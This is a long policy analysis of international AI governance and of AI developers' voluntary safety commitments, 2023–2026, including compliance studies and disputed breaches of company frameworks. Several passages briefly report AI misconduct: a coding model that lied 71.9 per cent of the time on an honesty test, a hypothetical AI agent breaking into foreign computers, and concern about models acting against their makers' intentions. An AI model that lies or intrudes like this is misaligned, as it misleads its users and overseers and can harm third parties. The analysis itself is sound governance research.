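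Shortly before the UN General Assembly that month, the leaders of more than 20 other countries, most of them European, went much further and urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. China and the United States did not endorse the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Trump told the assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and again dismissed concerns about it as a "hoax".

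The channel leaves both countries free to train and deploy whatever AI systems they like. The concession would be having to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure, perhaps revealing how a system works. The size of that concession is hard to estimate. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, notes that the White House gave no starting date and left open which incidents would count and what information each side would share.

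A channel like this makes sense even if nobody is threatening to regulate. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who expect it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim mistook an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliated, both sides could suffer. The agreement was also part of a wider trade package that included proposals to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Its timing may therefore owe more to the summit than to the campaign for binding rules.

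It could still lead to laws. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, was less hopeful. He thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

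Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two countries were establishing the channel and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing can safely recommend a stronger role for the UN while Washington opposes it, much as the Soviet Union could support rules for civil wars that embarrassed Britain and France. China's position would be better evidence of its intentions if the United States also supported a stronger UN role.

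### Britain's proposed compact

Britain has been promising and postponing AI regulation since it held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. At that summit, 28 nations, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks, but binding regulation was not one of the summit's goals, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments help test their models before release. Asked whether this was enough, he said that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually but would take too long to write, according to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*.

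Sunak's argument is a reasonable defence of voluntary agreements. A government may not know which rule it needs, and testing models can help it find out. But if the evidence is being gathered to prepare a law, a law should eventually follow. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) said the party had still not introduced a bill more than a year after winning the election, and attributed the delay to competing priorities.

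On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself faster than people could control it. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
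- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and criminals and other bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain would give up very little under these principles, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The compact is mainly an attempt to get other governments to accept limits on their companies. Burnham also asked developers to be transparent and offered them the help of Britain's AI Security Institute with independent testing. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, whose company is based in London, endorsed the proposed compact, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished.

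The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham said that waiting for it would be too slow (*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before then. But the G20 has no power to make law, and its leaders normally issue declarations that every member can accept. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain would have to persuade Trump, weaken the compact or leave the United States out.

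In 1949 Britain and France changed their positions partly because they were ashamed of being isolated. Mantilla attributes this to their being weakening empires that were competing with the Soviet Union for international approval. He adds in *Lawmaking Under Pressure Symposium* (2021) that they also worried about how they would look to their own citizens. An American president who presents his refusal as a sign of strength has less reason to mind isolation, unless voters start to object.

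### A first step towards law or a substitute for it

The weapons cases support the hope that weak limits grow into stronger ones. The Biological Weapons Convention followed Nixon's policy by less than three years. In 1980 Mexico fought for a review conference, and that conference agreed the laser ban 15 years later. Even the gap in Common Article 3 became less useful to governments as judges began to interpret the article in ways its British and French drafters could hardly have foreseen. In 1995 the international court for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia described what counts as an armed conflict, and in 2006 the US Supreme Court held that the article protected a prisoner linked to al-Qaeda.

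The documents better support the opposite reading. Hughes-Morgan and his colleagues wanted a weak agreement to avoid a strong one, and they succeeded for most of the weapons they cared about. Supporters of a landmine ban had to leave the official forum to get one. After the campaign against autonomous weapons had spent more than a decade in the same forum without winning a treaty, American officials were still presenting voluntary commitments as the better course.

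Whether a government also supports a binding rule is a useful clue to whether it means a voluntary one as a substitute. Nixon backed a treaty on the day he renounced biological weapons, and the Pentagon's laser policy included support for negotiations. On autonomous weapons, however, American delegates argued against a binding rule while they promoted a voluntary one. This case fits the idea of a substitute much better than the other two, even if the delegates sincerely believed that existing law was adequate.

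The value of the weapon probably matters even more. Armies had little use for germs or blinding lasers, so states gave up little by signing treaties against them. Military AI could decide battles, and advanced civilian AI could bring both wealth and power. The 1969 and 1995 cases don't show that a state will turn a voluntary limit into law when that means giving up something it badly wants. A treaty does make a voluntary promise harder to take back, as giving people the vote did in the franchise model.

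A substitute does the most harm where a real law was available. If the United States and China would have rejected any binding treaty on AI, their incident channel has displaced very little and might prevent a disaster. But Britain's Parliament can pass a law for companies operating in Britain without the agreement of Trump, Xi or the rest of the G20. A government that waits for a global compact before introducing the bill it promised is giving up a law it could have had.

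## What AI developers offered and asked for, 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. Over the next two years, developers wrote their own safety frameworks and signed international commitments in Seoul, and most signed a European code of practice. Meanwhile, the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. California's governor vetoed one bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, that same year and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025.

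| Offer | Pressure already present | Stricter rule then possible | What companies asked for | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Planned executive order, draft EU AI Act, new Chinese rules | Licences for the most powerful models, though Congress was not close to any law | OpenAI publicly favoured licensing | Executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025; no general AI safety law from Congress by the end of 2025 |
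| First company safety frameworks, September 2023 to May 2024 | The same, and the first international AI safety summit | EU duties for general-purpose models | Some companies, including Mistral AI, wanted lighter treatment in the AI Act | EU AI Act, 2024 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AI Act almost final, SB 1047 before California's legislature | SB 1047 | Industry pushed back against SB 1047; Anthropic later proposed a disclosure law | SB 1047 vetoed, September 2024; SB 53 signed, September 2025 |
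| EU code of practice, July 2025 | AI Act already passed | The Act itself, which binds companies that don't sign | European chief executives wanted a two-year pause | The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025 |

The laws in the last column came after the offers, but the offers did not necessarily cause them.

### Promises about the next model

By July 2023, AI companies were under growing pressure, with calls for regulation having begun soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT the previous November. China had just issued rules for generative AI and the EU had a draft of its AI Act, Quartz reported. The White House was preparing an executive order and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). But Congress was still gathering information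 and was not close to passing a national law, according to Mondaq's *AI leaders commit to White House supported guidelines*. Stricter American rules were possible, but the companies faced no vote on them that summer.

The companies offered little that would constrain them immediately. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text, which applies the promises about particular models only to models more powerful than any already released. It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the models for comparison. The companies could therefore go on selling all of these products as before. The promises about particular models would begin to matter when a company released a more powerful one, which all of them hoped to do.

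Several of the eight commitments required substantial work. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangers, including help with biological weapons, and to publish reports on what the models could and couldn't do. Other commitments added little burden. A company would protect an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) even without a president's request, to prevent the theft of its most valuable property. The eighth commitment, to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, doesn't limit what the companies can do. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article published at the time, said the companies were probably already following most of the list.

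The companies "intend" their promises to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. Although this clause implies that a law is coming, which on its face is the opposite of pre-emption, it sets no date and doesn't oblige anyone to support that law. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the clause, the companies' promises should have remained in effect after the revocation.

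In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts, which is far stricter than anything in the eight commitments. OpenAI's position is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that the commitments were simply a bargain to avoid regulation. OpenAI might have sincerely believed that licences were necessary. It might also have expected to obtain one more easily than a start-up could, which would make this regulation-seeking. Or it could have been asking for something it thought Congress would never pass. Its public statement on the day fits any of these explanations, since it presented the commitments as a contribution to the discussion of new laws.

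### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework that no law required. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

All three set a threshold for each danger they cover, meaning the level of ability at which the danger would become serious, as explained in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. For example, the threshold for biological weapons might be that a model gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a dangerous virus. If a new model comes close, the developer has to protect its weights against more skilled thieves and make the model much harder to misuse before releasing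 it.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments turned this private practice into a voluntary agreement. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point, a commitment absent from the White House text.

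The size of this concession depends on where the threshold lies. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company choose its own, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". A company that sets the threshold high enough may never have to stop anything. Companies could also change their approach later if they explained why in public. In the earlier models of pre-emption, citizens who understood these terms would treat the concession as much smaller than it sounds.

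CSIS considers the Seoul text one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compares, and thinks companies probably negotiated it with governments in the weeks beforehand. The companies may have wanted to keep the freedom to decide how to achieve safety, since their products and business models differ, and CSIS doesn't conclude that they wanted as little safety as possible. That freedom is plausibly a core interest, and a strict law would threaten it even for a company that already met every requirement.

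The signatories' public statements differed slightly on what should come next. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". IBM also mentioned effective regulation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the agreement, or safety work in general, without mentioning a law. A few sentences in a government press release are weak evidence, but no signatory seems to have insisted that the agreement should be enough by itself.

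A government can treat a voluntary agreement as enough without saying so. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

The deadline had an effect. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a rush of documents around the Paris summit in February 2025, with new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an update from Google DeepMind. Some developers that had shown no sign of writing a framework in 2023 now had one, although that does not show how closely they followed it.

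### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, differs from the earlier voluntary agreements because it describes one way to meet existing legal requirements. The AI Act already required developers to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, manage serious risks. Companies can still choose whether to sign the code, and its chapter on safety and security covers much of the same ground as their own frameworks.

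AI developers can sign a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A developer that doesn't sign must still follow those rules and show that it does by some other means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

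Signing could not prevent the AI Act, because the EU had already passed it, so signing is a poor example of a pre-emptive concession. Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act. The reward for signing is closer to the one Innes and Sam thought American manufacturers got from the 33/50 programme, where regulators seemed to go easier on companies that cooperated.

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, as Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August. The large developers behaved more differently than they had in Seoul:

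| Developer | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Mistral AI | Not among the seven | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not among the seven | Signed | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kroet (2025) noted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that companies that didn't sign would face more inspections, so Meta accepted some disadvantage by refusing. If Meta was right about the extra measures, the companies that signed conceded something the Act didn't require.

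Meta had signed both earlier documents, which had no statute behind them, but refused to sign the one that would affect how a regulator treated it. One company's choice can't establish a pattern, and Meta's objections to the content may have been sincere. Still, signing an unenforceable document is weaker evidence of a company's attitude to regulation than signing one with regulatory consequences.

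The objections also suggest what some companies most wanted to protect. xAI accepted the code's rules on severe risks but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. Google signed the whole code but complained about departures from EU copyright law and steps that would slow approvals, as Kroet (2025) reported. Another document about testing may be only a nuisance to a company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities, but a rule on what it can use to train those models, or how soon it can release them, affects its business more directly.

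In early July, the chief executives of leading European companies called for a two-year pause on both the Act and the code, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Civil society groups, by contrast, complained that drafts had watered down protections for people who use AI. After a law passes, companies and civil society groups can still fight over how strict it will be by trying to shape its detailed guidance.

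### California's two bills

SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, was much more demanding than anything the developers had offered. It placed duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors. One of its most disputed provisions, a "kill switch", would have required a complete shutdown of a model and its copies if the model crossed certain risk thresholds. CSIS notes that this went well beyond what European negotiators had considered for the AI Act.

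California's legislature passed this strict bill despite significant pushback from industry, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. If the Seoul commitments were meant to persuade California's legislators that a law was unnecessary, they failed.

"Industry" is a crude label for the opposition. A trade association may object to a bill that one of its members supports, and a company may ask for amendments without wanting the bill to fail. Only a developer's own letters, testimony and lobbying disclosures can show whether it supported a bill, opposed it or wanted it amended, and they should carry more weight than its statements at a summit.

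In June 2025, outside experts commissioned by Newsom published a report on frontier AI that centred on transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took the same approach. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require a kill switch. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but removed it before the final vote. Developers now have to disclose only whether they used one. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, lost a similar requirement after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition".

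Anthropic helped shape this debate more openly than most developers. While legislators were working on the state bills, it publicly proposed a transparency law that would require only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic also endorsed SB 53. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the companies.

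Anthropic's proposal shared the core of SB 53, but the legislators did not copy it. CSIS was surprised that the proposal did not require physical or computer security, unlike every other framework it compared. If Anthropic was conceding the disclosure rules to avoid something stricter, outside audits are an obvious candidate. But its support would look the same if it thought disclosure was the best rule that could pass.

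### The campaign against state laws

In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation. It was part of a large tax and spending bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

The moratorium would have been better for developers than most successful pre-emption, because it would have removed the threat of new state laws without requiring any restraint in return. Even the cigarette companies had to accept a warning on their packs in 1965 when Congress blocked stricter labels.

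The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money. In December an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month.

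The administration wanted a light national law that would override state laws. It was still unclear what "light" would mean, but Gallagher notes that the White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. A national law along those lines would have undone much of SB 53 without putting anything similar in its place.

None of this shows which developers asked for federal preemption, or on what terms. Two companies might both say they want a single national standard, one because it wants California's disclosure rules to apply everywhere so that it doesn't have to follow 50 versions, and the other because a weak federal rule would remove California's. It is useful to ask whether a company that writes to Congress would accept a national law at least as strict as the state law it wants to displace.

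### What policy experts saw

Much of what companies say to legislators is private, so researchers have tried interviewing other people who work on or around AI policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in January and February 2024. One was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and researchers, and people at American, European and British think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

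They showed the interviewees a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Form of influence | Interviews that called it important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
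| The status of company executives and experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

The first row is the most relevant to voluntary offers, because interviewees gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments as examples of it. They worried that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. One interviewee said that companies chose examples of responsible conduct either to show that a law was less necessary or to influence officials' idea of good practice. The same announcement could therefore help delay a law or become the model for one, and the company would not have to decide in advance which it preferred.

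The older theory of regulatory capture would predict that large companies demand strict rules to keep out small ones. Most interviewees instead feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought developers had no reason to do this because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business. That argument is weaker now, since Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of nearly $20 billion by early 2026.

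Interviewees disagreed about why companies sometimes support regulation. One said that some companies could genuinely agree that public health and safety should be a priority, but other interviewees were more sceptical. The former congressional staffer thought that a large company might want to turn its existing practices into law so that its competitors would have to catch up while it spent little more itself.

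Suppose that one developer already spends $20 million a year on its safety framework and a rival spends $5 million. A law requiring frameworks at the first developer's standard would cost it almost nothing extra, but would cost its rival another $15 million. Adding an outside audit would cost each of them $10 million more. The first developer therefore has a reason to support the basic law and oppose the audit, even if it believes that frameworks make everyone safer. Its public support for regulation and its private objections to the audit both follow from these costs, though they might look like hypocrisy to outsiders.

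Citing press reports, Wei and colleagues say many companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. According to a count they cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of those active that year. In Brussels, companies and their associations accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of Mistral, who lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company.

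The counts in the table show how many interviews identified a form of influence as important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a law. The interviewees were partly a convenience sample, many came from organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention, and the list they saw may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before Seoul and the fights over both Californian bills. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying they had while the debate is still going on. They add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

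### Delay or template

As early as July 2023, Mondaq's article acknowledged that the White House commitments might guide later regulation or forestall it. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called them a valuable first step but said they had to lead to binding rules.

The evidence that the offers delayed a law is fairly weak. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by the end of 2025, but it had not been close to passing one in 2023 either. The change of president, the wish to stay ahead of China and the usual difficulty of getting bills through Congress could each explain why it passed none. The EU still passed the AI Act after most of the leading developers had made voluntary commitments, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 after the Seoul summit. The evidence for delay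 is stronger in Britain, where officials pointed to voluntary agreements when journalists asked about binding ones, though the governing party also had other priorities.

The evidence that the offers became a template is much better. The Seoul text repeats the substance of all eight White House commitments in a single paragraph and calls them current best practice. It adds a safety framework, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted on their own. Sixteen months later, California's SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for large developers. CSIS finds the same four elements across the American and international rules it compares: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of the risks and measures to reduce them.

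Wildeford considers this a normal way to make good rules. Airlines adopted technical standards through their associations before American regulators wrote them into law. Companies can discover which practices work, and legislators can then require those practices of all companies, including those that never volunteered. A common practice can also gain legal force without a new statute. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a developer that skips a test its competitors routinely run may have a weaker defense if sued.

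Gallagher presents the same history as a warning. She says the laws followed the companies' frameworks because legislators could not pass laws that would have replaced those frameworks. The laws added penalties but let the companies decide what their frameworks should contain and whether they had followed them.

The history of the bills gives her view some support. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed while those that resembled industry practice became law. Legislators in California and New York tried to add outside evaluation and then took it out, though Illinois included it in a 2026 law, so the template did not limit legislation permanently. A template can therefore have some of the same effect as delay, because it gives a governor who dislikes a strict bill something milder to sign. Similarly, the vague wording of Common Article 3 gave Britain and France a rule on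 civil wars that they could accept. Nobody can say whether Newsom would have signed a version of SB 1047 if the companies had never written frameworks. He might have vetoed it anyway and had nothing to replace it with.

A law that requires companies to keep their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding measures for them. The more detailed policy remained voluntary, and Anthropic later dropped its central promise to pause. The maximum penalty for breaching SB 53 is $1 million, which is unlikely to deter a company of this size, but lawyers may still advise against putting a promise in a legally binding document when a vaguer one would comply.

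## Whether AI developers kept their commitments

Both the formal models and the history of the cigarette advertising code suggest that a developer gives up very little by making a promise it can break without penalty. How well AI developers kept their 2023 and 2024 promises therefore helps show how much they conceded. There is little evidence on this, because the White House commitments did not make anyone responsible for checking compliance.

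### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies that eventually signed: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. A company got a point only if the researchers found enough evidence in its own public documents by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 per cent). The whole team settled the rest.

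The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies scored highly for doing what they would have done anyway.

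| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
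| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The best result overstates how well the companies did. Half of them made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark and mostly received the points by default. The other half averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, but the paper is inconsistent about the score of Palantir, a software company. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir scored zero, as in the paper's list of eleven companies with no points, or 23 per cent if it got full marks, as in the detailed table. At least ten of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

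### One point in detail

One of the three indicators for protecting weights comes from a promise to limit access to people "whose job function requires it". The researchers gave a company the point if they found a public document in which it said it did this for its main model. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got the point. Anthropic did not, because its scaling policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that the company restricted access to the weights.

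A more generous scorer might have given Anthropic the point. An October 2024 entry in the company's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes security measures for its more dangerous future models. Anthropic planned to grant staff only temporary access to weights, with as few permissions as possible, and to require a justification and approval each time. It called the descriptions non-binding, but added that many of the measures were already in place. Outsiders cannot tell from either score how many people could copy the weights at Anthropic or at OpenAI.

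The study therefore measures what companies disclose, which may be quite different from what they do. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a detailed account of a security system could help a thief. A zero may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published no evidence of keeping it. The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, but Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

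Nobody seems to have repeated the assessment for all 16 companies with evidence from 2025 or 2026. Later assessments mostly concern the developers' own safety frameworks, some of which contain promises specific enough to tell whether they were broken.

### The Seoul deadline

Three developers already had a safety framework, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs around the Seoul deadline of February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but it was mostly placeholders, according to Gallagher, and xAI did not publish a more complete version until August.

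*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. If the count is complete, at least four of the 16 signatories still had none ten months after the deadline, and more if some of the twelve companies were not signatories.

The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria covering how each company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored poorly. Stelling and colleagues allow that this may be natural in such a young field, since they took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades. Their more serious complaint is that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether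 it did what it promised. Most companies could therefore meet the Seoul deadline without promising anything that an outsider could test.

### Disputed breaches

Gallagher reports that the Midas Project has looked for cases where a developer's conduct conflicted with its framework. Its clearest case is xAI, whose August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do.

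The case against OpenAI depends more on interpretation. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Midas Project argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its makers' intentions. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the framework. No independent body existed to settle the dispute before the release.

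Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update makes a model materially more capable. That same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that existing evaluations covered the update, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project infers that users had been running Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update, which is plausible but unproven.

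In these cases the developers defended themselves by interpreting their own rules, whereas a cigarette company that ignored its industry's code had to deal, for a while, with an outside administrator. The cases can't show how often developers break their promises, because they come from a watchdog that looks for failures.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

It is simpler for a developer to change a rule than to argue about what it means. Anthropic's first scaling policy contained probably the most demanding promise any leading developer had made. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The promise stayed in the policy through several revisions, though Anthropic loosened other parts.

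Some of those revisions followed small failures to comply. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the security standard for its more dangerous models, it dropped the requirement that the standard stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model. Anthropic decided on these changes alone, though they may have been sensible.

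The company dropped the pledge to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest protections are now in the second category, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". What remains of the pledge depends on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
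|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

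"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. The table doesn't cover a race in which a competitor has such a model and poor safeguards. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is the one in which the old pledge would have hurt the company most.

Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The danger thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. An extensive laboratory trial had not resolved the question. The strictest protections might be impossible for one company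 to achieve, and American politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the pledge had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. On his account, such a pledge can fail without anyone visibly breaking it, because a company that must stop whenever its own test finds a danger has a strong reason to doubt the test.

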